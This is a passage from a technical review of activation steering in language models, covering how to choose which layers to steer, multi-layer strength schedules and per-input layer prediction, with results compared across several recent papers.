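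Billa also tested the common practice of steering at the middle layer, using a vector meant to replace London with Paris. At layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the example completions did not change. At layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, the vector had no effect at layer 8 but worked at layer 13.

### Single words and broad traits

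One objection to these results is that all the answers are single tokens. Close to the output, few layers remain to alter the effect of steering, so steering there comes close to writing the answer directly. If so, almost any late layer would work, and there would be little need for a score to choose one. Billa's comparison on Gemma-2-2B largely supports this objection. The table gives ΔP for each way of choosing the layer.

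| Task | Best of all 26 layers | Highest A_lin | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 |

Always steering at layer 24, the second to last, gets 79% to 100% of the best possible effect without any computation to choose the layer. The results in the A_lin column also depend on leaving out the last layer. For geography, A_lin is highest at the last layer, where steering produced 0.1% of the best effect.

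A steering vector can't produce a broad trait such as honesty by promoting a single word, even when the test is a two-choice question. In the questions used for CAA, the answer that shows the trait is equally often A and B, so a vector that simply favoured A would help on half the questions and hurt on the rest. To work on both halves, the vector has to change how the model evaluates the question, and it has to do so early enough for the remaining layers to turn that evaluation into a letter.

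Raj's layer choices fit this explanation. For seven behaviours in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the best layers were 12 to 16. In Llama 3.1 8B, Billa found that A_lin was zero for the first 70–80% of the network and peaked at layers 25 to 31. The two studies used different concepts, but anyone who used A_lin to choose layers for Raj's behaviours would probably have picked layers far too late in the network.

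Billa tests only one broader behaviour, refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Across eight layers, steering generally had more effect at layers that better separated harmful from harmless prompts (rank correlation 0.945). This supports using separation as a score, but separation is a different measure from A_lin, and the middle layer also worked here. Billa leaves systematic tests on longer answers, and on properties such as sentiment, to future work. For now, the Profile is best suited to facts with one-word answers.

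### LayerNavigator

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, score layers using the pairs of examples that produce the steering vector. The method needs no single correct token, so it can apply to broad traits. It gives each layer the sum of two terms:

S = D + C

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, set out how to compute both. The operator first standardises the activations, rescaling each entry to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the examples at that layer. D, the discriminability, measures how well the two classes separate along the steering direction v:

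D = (variation between the class averages along v) / (total variation along v)

It runs from 0, when the class averages coincide, to 1, when all the variation lies between the classes. C, the consistency, is the average cosine similarity between v and the difference for each pair:

C = (1/N) Σ cos(δᵢ, v), where δᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻

C is high when the pairs agree on a direction, so that one average vector represents them well.

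The choice of layer can depend on how the examples are worded. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) swapped in synonyms, changed characters or replaced words in the questions while roughly keeping their meaning, and the top-ranked layer moved by up to 17 positions. That maximum came from attack methods designed to make steering fail, so ordinary rewording may move the layer less. Building the vectors from the altered questions made some of them more robust, but LayerNavigator then failed to find the layers where these new vectors worked best.

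### TopoSteer

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a score should also take account of how far apart the individual differences are. Their method, TopoSteer, works in three steps:

1. Standardise the activations and compute the difference δᵢ for each pair. Each difference is a point in space.
2. Join the points with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them all. To build it, link the two closest points, then keep adding the shortest link that joins two separate groups.
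3. Add up the lengths of the links. The layer with the longest tree ranks first.

Adding the same vector to every difference moves all the points together and leaves the tree unchanged. The average difference therefore affects the score only through the standardisation, even though it is the vector the operator will add to the model. The standardisation shortens the tree where the classes are further apart.

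A small example shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose that four pairs give these differences at two layers, P and Q:

P: (3, 0), (5, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1)

Q: (1, 0), (7, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3)

The average is (4, 0) at both layers, so the steering vector is the same. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the numbers as already standardised and place each pair of activations at δ/2 and −δ/2. Then

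D = m² / (m² + s²)

where m is the length of the average difference and s² is the variance of the differences along it. At P, m² is 16 and the differences deviate from the average by −1, 1, 0 and 0 along the first coordinate, so s² is 0.5 and D is 16/16.5. At Q, the deviations are three times as large, so s² is 4.5 and D is 16/20.5.

For C, the first two differences at each layer point along the average, so their cosine with it is 1. The other two have a cosine of 4/√17, or about 0.97, at P and 4/5 at Q. The tree connects the four points with three links, each √2 long at P and 3√2 long at Q.

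| | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminability, D | 0.970 | 0.780 |
| Consistency, C | 0.985 | 0.900 |
| LayerNavigator score, D + C | 1.955 | 1.680 |
| TopoSteer score, tree length | 4.24 | 12.73 |

LayerNavigator ranks P first and TopoSteer ranks Q first. Both methods standardise these numbers at each layer, which narrows TopoSteer's gap to 6.7 against 8.9 but changes neither ranking.

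Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this for D. If the differences spread out around a fixed average and the standardisation is held fixed, D always falls and the tree always grows. The proof shows that the scores can disagree, but not which of them predicts steering better. It is also not obvious why a long tree should be good for steering. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a long tree can come from two separate groups of examples joined by a long link, in which case the average vector may point into the gap and represent neither group. To check for this, they report the longest link's share of the tree's total length.

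### How well TopoSteer chooses

Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods on five chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and six traits, including conscientiousness and following a religion. They used about 700 pairs per trait to build and score the vectors, then measured the average probability of the answer that shows the trait on 100 new yes-or-no questions. They steered one, two or three layers in each model, which gives 15 comparisons.

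They report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of these, tied in one and lost in four. But that count does not describe the main version of the method. It matches a variant that scales every difference to a length of 1 before building the tree, and taking the better of the two versions each time gives the same count. The main version won 7, tied 1 and lost 7. Averaging the published results over all 15 settings gives this comparison:

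| How the layers were chosen | Average probability of the target answer | Wins–ties–losses against LayerNavigator |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% | |
| Discriminability alone | 77.1% | 4–0–11 |
| At random from the middle third | 77.5% | 2–0–13 |
| LayerNavigator | 78.8% | |
| TopoSteer, main version | 78.9% | 7–1–7 |
| TopoSteer, unit-length variant | 81.5% | 10–1–4 |

LayerNavigator and the main version of TopoSteer score almost the same, and both beat randomly chosen middle layers by less than 1.5 points. In 10 of the 15 settings, the main version of TopoSteer was within one point of random. Each of those results covers only 600 questions, so gaps this small could easily be noise. The gains were larger in the smallest Llama model, where the main version beat random by 6 points with two layers and 7 with three.

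The unit-length variant's overall lead comes almost entirely from one model, Qwen2.5-3B, where it averaged 76.4% against LayerNavigator's 64.9%. Over the other four models, the variant averaged 82.8%, the main version 83.1% and LayerNavigator 82.3%.

The most striking case is conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B with three layers steered. LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23, and the probability fell from 69.4% without steering to 51.6%. The unit-length variant chose layers 33 to 35, at the end of the network, and reached 84.9%. With so few layers left, the vector can hardly have changed how the model judged each question. It may instead have corrected a general leaning towards yes or no, which would raise this score without making the model's ordinary answers more conscientious. Steering strength may also have mattered, because the coefficient was 1 at every layer, whatever the relative strength.

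The variant's success is also hard to reconcile with the idea behind LayerNavigator. When all the differences have the same length, the tree's length depends only on their directions. The variant therefore favours layers where the directions vary more across examples, which is roughly what C penalises.

### Prompt-boundary alignment

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for agreement. "Rank-1" means steering with a single direction. They tested 20 broad traits in free-form text, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, so their results are more relevant to traits like honesty than results from tests on single words.

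For each trait, they put 100 questions to the model under five pairs of opposing prompts. At each layer, they take the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, which gives 500 differences. The prompt-boundary alignment is the average cosine similarity between every two of these differences:

A(ℓ) = 2/(N(N − 1)) Σ cos(δᵢ, δⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

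In the example above, the alignment is 0.96 at layer P and 0.75 at layer Q, which ranks the two layers in the same order as LayerNavigator does. The steering vector is computed from different activations, averaged over the tokens of the answer, because vectors computed that way steered better.

Robertson and colleagues use the alignment to narrow the search, then make the final choice by testing. Their search program tries 50 combinations of layer and coefficient, using earlier results to pick the next combination, while a language model judges the answers. They compared a search over all layers with one over the 15 layers with the highest alignment, in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The narrower search needed 8.2 trials on average to reach 95% of its best score, against 13.7 for the full search. The best score changed by only 0.16 on a 100-point scale. Some of the reduction in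 trials may come from having fewer layers to try, since 15 is less than a fifth of the 80 layers in the Llama model.

The restriction noticeably hurt results in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and trait, by up to 10.8 points. This happened mainly when alignment at the end of the prompt and alignment over the answer followed unrelated patterns across the layers. An operator can check for that before steering and search more layers if necessary.

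The same differences also give some idea of how hard a trait will be to steer. Robertson and colleagues define granularity as the average similarity between differences for the same question, divided by the overall alignment. For example, an average similarity of 0.6 and an overall alignment of 0.3 give a granularity of 2. In that case, different prompts give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next, so a single average vector is a compromise. Traits with higher granularity tended to reach lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and take more trials to tune (0.44), but both correlations are moderate, so granularity is only a rough guide.

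### Why the easiest layer to detect may not be the best to steer

Another approach is to train a classifier at each layer to detect the concept, then steer the layers where the classifiers are most accurate. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) ranks layers this way and steers the top few. The method assumes that a layer where the concept is easy to detect is also a good place to change it.

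Billa's results show how choosing a layer by classifier accuracy can fail. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer. The residual stream there has 2,304 entries, so a classifier can nearly always find a direction that separates two groups, whether or not the model uses it. On sequences such as days of the week, steering at the classifier's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. On arithmetic, the classifier's layer did almost as well as the best one, 0.113 compared with 0.130. Because accuracy was so high everywhere, which layer the classifier ranks first may be partly luck.

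A method that detects answers better can lead to a worse choice of layer for steering. The tuned lens recovers answers at earlier layers than the logit lens, but steering at the layers where it was most accurate gave only 47% of the best effect for sequences and 8% for analogies. Geography was the only task where its most accurate layer was also the best one to steer.

Detecting a concept requires only that the information is present, but steering also requires the rest of the model to respond to the change. At an early layer, the concept can be present in a form that later layers don't use in the way steering requires. At a late layer, it can remain in the residual stream after the model has used it. Bajwa and Poesio's results for sycophancy and high stakes fit the second pattern, since their classifiers worked best at layers well after the ones they chose for steering.

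Measuring separation along the steering vector itself avoids part of the problem, because the score then concerns the direction that the operator will actually add. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, report that one such measure, d′, reliably identifies the best layer for steering. In its usual definition, d′ is the gap between the class averages divided by the standard deviation within the classes. For two classes of equal size, this means that

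D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

so D and d′ rank the layers identically if they use the same activations and direction. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues chose a single layer by D alone, it beat a random middle layer in only two of five models. The two studies may differ in their behaviours, models or standardisation, and nobody has yet compared all these scores on the same free-form tasks. In the meantime, an operator can use them to decide which layers to test first, but should include a few middle layers chosen at random to check that the score is helping.

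## Steering several layers at once

An operator who steers several layers has to decide how strongly to steer each one. If layer ℓ has its own vector v_ℓ and its own coefficient α_ℓ, the intervention at that layer is

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + α_ℓ v_ℓ

A depth schedule is a rule that sets every α_ℓ. The simplest one steers a single layer and leaves the other coefficients at zero. Others steer a few separate layers, a band of neighbouring layers, or the whole network at equal strength. The strength can also rise and fall gradually with depth.

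In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) steer models that produce both text and images by adding vectors to bands of four consecutive layers, or eight in a model that is twice as deep. They place the bands a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. They preferred bands to single layers because bands steered more strongly. This is partly to be expected, because every vector has a length of 1 and every layer in the band gets the same coefficient, so a band of four adds four times as much as a single layer at that coefficient.

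Zeng and colleagues preferred steering a band of layers to steering all of them because they could then see where in the network the steering works. Vectors made from text changed images most when applied at the middle band in all three of their models. Vectors made from images changed text most at the early band in one model and at the late band in the other two.

*Steering by Influence* (2026) steers every layer except the first and last at the same strength. The method scores how much each training example matters for the concept, and these scores were concentrated in the middle layers. The paper suggests steering those layers more strongly to interfere less with the early and late ones, but does not test this.

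### The Gaussian schedule

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, had already tested a schedule of that shape. The coefficients follow a Gaussian, or bell curve:

α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here μ is the layer at the centre of the curve, halfway through the network, and σ is the width of the curve in layers.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, the centre is layer 16 and the width is 4. Layer 16 gets a coefficient of 1. Four layers away, at layers 12 and 20, the exponent is −16/32 and the coefficient is 0.61. Eight layers away, at layers 8 and 24, the exponent is −64/32 and the coefficient is 0.14. At layers 4 and 28, the coefficient is 0.01. The coefficients across all layers sum to about 10.

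The total is about 2.5σ, as long as the curve fits inside the network. Because the peak stays at 1, increasing σ increases the overall steering strength as well as the spread.

Pushes at different layers add up in the residual stream, so ten small ones in the same direction can have much the same direct effect as one large one. Any comparison between schedules therefore needs to account for the total push. An equal-budget comparison holds the total fixed and varies only how the layers share it, though the total can be measured in more than one way. The table shows five ways to share a total of 10 among 32 layers, using vectors of length 1.

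| Schedule | Coefficients | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Three separate layers | 3.33 each | 10 | 33.3 |
| Band of eight layers | 1.25 each | 10 | 12.5 |
| Gaussian, width 4 | up to 1 | 10 | 7.1 |
| All 32 layers equally | 0.31 each | 10 | 3.1 |

If the vectors at different layers all point the same way, their lengths add, so the sum of the lengths is the right measure of total strength. If they are at right angles to each other, the combined length is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths, and holding the plain sum fixed would make the single-layer schedule by far the strongest in the table. Real vectors fall somewhere between these two cases.

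### Honesty under pressure

Góral and colleagues used the schedule to make models more honest. They built each layer's vector by running PCA on the differences between honest and dishonest prompts. They measured the effect on MASK, a benchmark of more than 1,500 examples that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. MASK uses neutral questions to elicit the model's belief and other prompts to pressure it to say something else, for example by having it continue a draft that contains a falsehood. The benchmark compares the two answers, so a model that is simply mistaken doesn't count as dishonest.

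They tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the schedule raised the honesty score from 20.8 to 38.0. Three other models show how much the comparison with a single layer varied:

| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Gaussian schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

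Steering one layer made both Qwen models less honest than no steering, while the schedule made them more honest. In Mistral, steering one layer did better than the schedule by nearly 8 points. The schedule beat both alternatives in six of the seven models according to the paper's results section, but in five according to its conclusion.

The paper lists control of the total amount of steering among its contributions, but it doesn't seem to have controlled for this when comparing the schedule with a single layer. Góral and colleagues tuned the two methods separately, searching over the layer and coefficient for one and the centre and width for the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best single layer was layer 10 with a coefficient of 2. The coefficients of a Gaussian schedule with a peak of 1 add up to 2 only if its width is about 0.8, which would confine the steering almost entirely to three layers.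 If the total is measured by the sum of squares instead, the two methods match at a width of about 2.3. Any curve wider than that steers more in total than the single layer by either measure, so the gain over one layer could come from the extra steering rather than from spreading it out.

The results of steering one layer in the Qwen models are also surprisingly poor. A search over coefficients can always choose very weak steering, which should barely change the score. A tuned setting that does clearly worse than no steering suggests that the search was too coarse, or that its result didn't carry over from the validation questions. Either problem would make the schedule look better by comparison. Góral and colleagues tuned both methods on a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on all of it, so both methods' scores include questions used for tuning.

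A second experiment did hold the total fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, Góral and colleagues compared the Gaussian with three other ways of spreading the same amount of steering:

- **Random.** The layers share the total at random.
- **Uniform.** Every layer gets the same share.
- **Box.** A band of neighbouring layers shares the total equally, and the other layers get nothing.

The Gaussian gave the largest gain in honesty in both models. This is good evidence that the distribution over layers matters, because the same total amount of steering had different effects depending on where it was applied. It is weaker evidence for the bell shape in particular. The box was centred on the best single layer, which was layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the formula for the Gaussian puts its centre at layer 16. The Gaussian's centre and width were also tuned, but unless that tuning moved its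 centre to layer 10, the box and the Gaussian differed in position as well as shape. A fairer test would try the box at several positions and widths.

The paper also describes the fixed quantity in two ways, as a "total steering norm", which sounds like the sum in the table above, and as an "energy budget", which sounds like the sum of squares. If the sum of squares were fixed at 7.1, the uniform schedule would have a coefficient of 0.47 at each layer instead of 0.31, or about 50% more steering.

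Góral and colleagues tested the schedule only on MASK, so we don't know whether it makes these models worse at reasoning or general knowledge, or whether it does more or less damage than steering a single layer to get the same gain in honesty. That comparison would matter more than the honesty scores alone to an operator who can accept only a limited loss of capability.

### Steering every layer

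Spreading the steering over the whole network has helped in some models and hurt in others. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compared one layer with all layers using vectors that they derived from fine-tuning. They first train a small weight update, called a LoRA adapter, for each behaviour. They then work out how a layer's output begins to change as the adapter's strength s increases from zero:

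h′(s) ≈ h + s · (∂h′/∂s at s = 0)

The derivative depends on the prompt, so the method averages it over many prompts and uses the average as the steering vector. The approximation ignores curvature, and the bound on its error grows with the square of s. An advantage of the method is that it gives each layer with an adapter its own vector to use in place of that layer's weight update.

The experiments steered three models towards three styles, singly and in every combination. The styles were explaining things through elaborate analogies, writing in bullet points, and using archaic, sophisticated language. A trained classifier judged whether each answer showed a requested style, and the table gives the average share that did.

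| Model | One layer | All layers | Effective layer count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 11.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 20.3 |

The loss in Mistral was uneven. Bullet points hardly changed (63.5% with one layer, 64.7% with all of them), but sophisticated language fell from 47.5% to 41.2% and analogies fell from 16.6% to 0.3%. These figures come from adapters merged with a procedure that Kunda and colleagues designed. Adding the adapters together instead also produced a large gain in Qwen, a small one in Gemma and a loss in Mistral.

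The last column measures how widely the steering was really spread, since the vectors at some layers may be very short. If p_ℓ is layer ℓ's share of the total squared length of the vectors, the effective layer count is

P = 1 / Σ p_ℓ²

If K layers have equally long vectors and the others have none, P is K. For the Gaussian in the earlier example, P is about 10. Qwen had the most concentrated steering and gained most from using all its layers. But Gemma spread its steering more widely than Mistral and still gained slightly, so these three models don't show a clear relationship between concentration and gain.

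Kunda and colleagues chose the layer for single-layer steering by scoring how well each layer separated the two kinds of text, but such scores don't always identify the layer where steering works best. Some of Qwen's gain may therefore come from comparing against a poorly chosen layer. They also didn't hold the total amount of steering fixed, so steering at all layers may have been too strong for Mistral.

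Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, found a clearer case of harm with a different kind of intervention. They amplify existing neurons instead of adding a vector. In each layer's MLP, they find the neurons most active on questions about a given subject, then multiply the top 100 by 1.5 and the next 400 by 1.2. They tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge benchmark, using Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers.

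Without steering, the model answered 31.56% of the questions correctly. Amplifying neurons in all 36 layers reduced this to 29.41%. Pan and colleagues then tried each layer alone on a validation set and kept the 21 layers where accuracy rose. Steering those 21 together gave 32.92% on new questions, 1.36 points higher than without steering.

The gain is still small for an intervention in 21 layers. The best single layer, layer 18, raised accuracy by 1.17 points on the validation questions, so the other 20 may have added very little, although the two figures come from different questions. The effect also varied widely between subjects, with chemistry rising by 5.3 points and philosophy falling by 5.0. Pan and colleagues then replaced the fixed multipliers with ones that a trained gate sets for each question.

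### How many layers to add

Between one layer and all of them, the benefit of each extra layer tends to shrink. The TopoSteer tests by Nguyen and colleagues show this when the results are split by the number of steered layers. With the main version of the score choosing the layers, the average probability of the target answer was:

| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
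| Llama, 3B | 66.7% | 72.8% | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| Llama, 8B | 77.6% | 83.4% | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.3% | 64.9% | 60.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| Average | 75.3% | 78.0% | 79.3% | 79.4% |

Steering the first layer added 2.7 points on average, the second another 1.2 and the third another 0.1. Only the 8B Llama model gained noticeably from a third layer, and Qwen2.5-3B did worse with two layers steered than with none. Average MMLU accuracy changed little, but Nguyen and colleagues combined the results for one, two and three layers in their main comparison, which could hide a larger loss with three.

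Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered up to five layers at once and found a sharper decline. They tested six traits in Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B, again using yes-or-no questions. One of their methods ranks the layers by how well each steers alone, then steers the top few together on every input. In Llama, the average probability of the target answer rose from 77.6% unsteered to 85.3% with one layer and 86.4% with two. It then fell to 82.0% with three and 73.6% with four, which is worse than no steering. This method ranked the layers using the answers to the test questions, so the decline isn't due to a poor guess about which layers steer well. In Aya, which responded less to steering in general, the figures for zero to three layers were 86.8%, 88.7%, 89.5% and 89.2%.

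Part of the explanation is that the best single layers lie close together in the middle of the network and their vectors point in similar directions (with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama), so steering them together is much like steering one layer several times. In Llama, steering also favoured yes over no. For every trait, steering the fixed layers raised the probability of the target answer by about 10 to 19 points when that answer was yes, and lowered it when the answer was no. With more layers, this bias can override the answer the model would have given without steering. Out of 2,400 evaluations across both models, the method made 12 correct answers wrong with one layer, while with five layers it made 249 correct answers wrong and corrected only 228 wrong ones.

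Reducing the strength at each layer prevented most of this. Nelwan and Wicaksono compared a coefficient of 1 at every steered layer with a coefficient of

α = 1/√K

where K is the number of layers. This keeps the sum of squares at 1 however many layers there are. With four layers in Llama, each coefficient falls to 0.5. The average change in the target answer's probability went from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 10.1. They also asked the models to explain their answers and measured the perplexity of the explanations with a separate small model. At full strength it rose by 143 on average, and at half strength by 3. Most of the rise at full strength came from one trait, the desire to create allies, where the text became repetitive. The other traits seldom had such failures.

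Steering four layers at 0.5 and steering two layers at 1 can be roughly compared, because the coefficients add up to 2 in both cases. Steering two layers gained 8.9 points, and steering four gained 10.1. Spreading the same total over more layers was therefore slightly better here, but the difference is small and comes from one model, and the vectors at the added layers may not have the same length.

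Dividing each vector's strength by √K keeps the combined direct push constant only if the vectors are at right angles. For example, four equally long vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.65 between each pair, each applied at half strength, add up to about 1.7 times one vector at full strength. Keeping the push constant in that case requires dividing by more than √K, and if the vectors were parallel, it would require dividing by K.

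### Recomputing the vectors after each injection

A second problem is that steering one layer changes the activations in later layers, so vectors computed for those layers from the unsteered model may no longer fit. Zou and colleagues dealt with this by recomputing the vectors in order, starting from the earliest layer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this helps. In the simultaneous version, they compute all the vectors once, choose the layers and steer them together. The sequential version works in rounds:

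1. Run the contrasting examples through the unsteered model, compute a vector and a score for every layer, and steer the layer with the highest score.
2. Run the examples again with that layer steered. Recompute the vectors and scores, and steer the best of the remaining layers as well.
3. Repeat until the chosen number of layers is reached.

The sequential method takes a separate run through all the examples for each steered layer, instead of one run in total, and it didn't improve the results overall. With the main version of TopoSteer, it did worse in 8 of the 10 combinations of model and number of layers, and scored 0.4 points lower on average across all ten. With LayerNavigator choosing the layers, it did better in 6 of 10, by an average of 0.1 points. The largest change for either was a drop of 2.4 points, in the smaller Llama model with three layers steered.

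The effect may be small partly because the operator adds the same vector to the positive and the negative examples. The addition cancels when the operator subtracts one activation from the other, so the difference at the steered layer doesn't change. The difference can change only at later layers, and only if they respond to the added vector differently in the two examples. If the second chosen layer comes before the first, the second layer's vector doesn't change.

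The order of the rounds also limits what this test can show, because Nguyen and colleagues steer the highest-scoring layer first, regardless of its depth. If the next round picks an earlier layer, the vector at the later one becomes out of date, and they don't recompute it. The sequential version also chooses its layers again in every round, so any difference could come from different layers as well as from better vectors. To separate these two causes, an experimenter would have to fix the layers, work through them in order of depth and change only the vectors.

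### Using the number of layers to control strength

If steering more layers strengthens the effect, an operator can control the strength by changing the number of steered layers and keeping the coefficient fixed. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) do this with DIRECTER, a method that increases a model's attention to the instructions in its prompt.

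DIRECTER works on attention instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. For every earlier token, an attention layer stores a vector called a key, which affects how much attention later tokens pay to it. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction tokens by 100 in each steered layer. Before it generates an answer, it ranks the layers by steering each one alone and measuring how much this changes the attention inputs and outputs throughout the network. Then, for each new token, it goes through these steps:

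1. Compute the model's ordinary probabilities for the next token.
2. Steer all the layers and see which token becomes the most likely.
3. Accept the steered result if the ordinary model gave that token at least half the probability of its own first choice.
4. Otherwise, drop the lower-ranked half of the layers and try again. In a 32-layer model, the number goes from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If even one layer fails the test, use the ordinary result.

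Suppose the unsteered model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.40. DIRECTER then accepts only tokens to which the unsteered model gives at least half that probability, or 0.20. If steering all 32 layers makes a token with an unsteered probability of 0.10 the most likely, DIRECTER rejects it and steers 16 layers instead. If the most likely token now has an unsteered probability of 0.25, DIRECTER accepts it. When no other token reaches half the probability of the unsteered model's first choice, steering could not change the choice, so DIRECTER skips it to save time.

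Kang and Kim controlled the strength of steering through the number of layers rather than the multiplier, because the multiplier's effect on the model's internal activations levelled off almost immediately. Accuracy stayed about the same for multipliers from 10 to 100,000. This is probably because attention converts its scores into shares that add up to 1, so once the instruction tokens dominate those shares, larger keys can't give them much more. Adding layers in order of rank increased the effect smoothly.

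On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, DIRECTER raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 77.5% to 81.8%. Kang and Kim also tried keeping the number of steered layers fixed throughout the answer. Steering one or two layers improved accuracy slightly, but steering more reduced it steeply. The ranking of the layers also mattered, though less than the ability to reduce the number of steered layers during the answer. Accuracy was 80.2% with the layers in random order and 79.0% with the ranking reversed, both above the unsteered model.

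Controlling strength by changing the number of steered layers is less obviously useful for ordinary steering vectors. Their coefficient doesn't go through the same conversion into shares, so it already allows fine adjustments, and changing the number of layers also changes where the intervention acts. Steering half as many layers may therefore weaken the effect, change it, or both. If the aim is only to weaken the steering, lowering all the coefficients by the same factor preserves the relative strengths across layers and is easier to interpret.

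## Choosing different layers for different inputs

A layer sweep usually finds the layer that works best on average, and the operator then steers at that layer for every input. This may have little effect on some inputs and push others in the wrong direction. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) train a small network to choose a layer for each input. In their example, steering a model towards positive reviews may involve ideas about acting for a film and ideas about flavour for a restaurant. If the model represents these ideas at different layers, the best layer to steer will differ too.

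### A toy model with two best layers

Gadgil and colleagues first show that this can happen, using a model small enough to work out by hand. It reads one of four tokens and turns it into two numbers, a and b, at layer 1. Layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the others. The score for the target behaviour simplifies to

u = 2a − 1 + g(b)

where a and b are the values at layer 2. The function g is 0 at b = 0 and falls steadily to −3 at b = 4. It stays there until b = 12, then rises by 0.75 per unit, so it is back at 0 when b = 16 and reaches 3 when b = 20.

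In this model, the CAA vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. Adding one or the other gives these scores:

| Token | (a, b) at layer 1 | Unsteered | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

Both vectors raise a by 1, which adds 2 to the score, but they affect b differently. For tokens 1 and 3, b is already negative at layer 1. Subtracting 6 there makes no difference, because layer 2 sets b to zero anyway. Adding 4 at layer 2 moves b from 0 to 4, which lowers the score by 3. For tokens 2 and 4, steering at layer 1 reduces b from 16 to 10, which also lowers the score by 3, while steering at layer 2 increases b to 20, which raises the score by 3.

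For every token, steering at the wrong layer is worse than not steering. But Gadgil and colleagues chose the numbers to produce this result, which also depends on using a score that falls and then rises as b grows. If the score were a linear function of the model's outputs, layer 2 would be best for all four tokens. So the example shows that the best layer can depend on the input, but not how often this happens in real models.

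### How much the best layer varies

To find out, Gadgil and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40. They used 13 behaviours with 1,000 two-choice questions each. For every question, they steered with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded

log p(target answer) − log p(other answer)

Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these seven points. A slope of 1.5 means raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by e^1.5, or about 4.5. A negative slope means the vector makes the target answer less likely on that question.

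Steering each question at its own best layer raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with using the best fixed layer for each behaviour. On average, a question's best layer was 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

These gains are upper limits. Finding a question's best layer means steering at every layer and checking each result against the target answer, which an operator doesn't have for a new input. The best layer also can't do worse than the fixed layer, because the fixed layer is one of the layers tried.

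Some researchers treat the best layer as stable. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), for example, uses a fixed intermediate layer because earlier work found that the best layer was consistent across datasets. That finding is compatible with the best layer varying between inputs, since a layer can have the best average in every dataset and still be a poor choice for many of the questions.

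### Predicting the layer from the prompt

Gadgil and colleagues train a separate predictor for each behaviour, in four steps:

1. Steer each training question at every layer, and label the question with the layer where its steerability is highest.
2. Drop the layers that are never the best for any question. This leaves about 24 of 32 layers in Llama and 35 of 40 in Qwen.
3. Turn each prompt into a list of 3,072 numbers with an OpenAI embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers.
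4. Train a small network to predict the label from those numbers.

For each new prompt, the network predicts a layer and the operator steers at that layer. The labelling takes 7 hours per behaviour for Llama and 11 for Qwen, but choosing a fixed layer requires the same sweep. Training the network takes less than a second with CAA vectors, and each prediction adds at most half a second.

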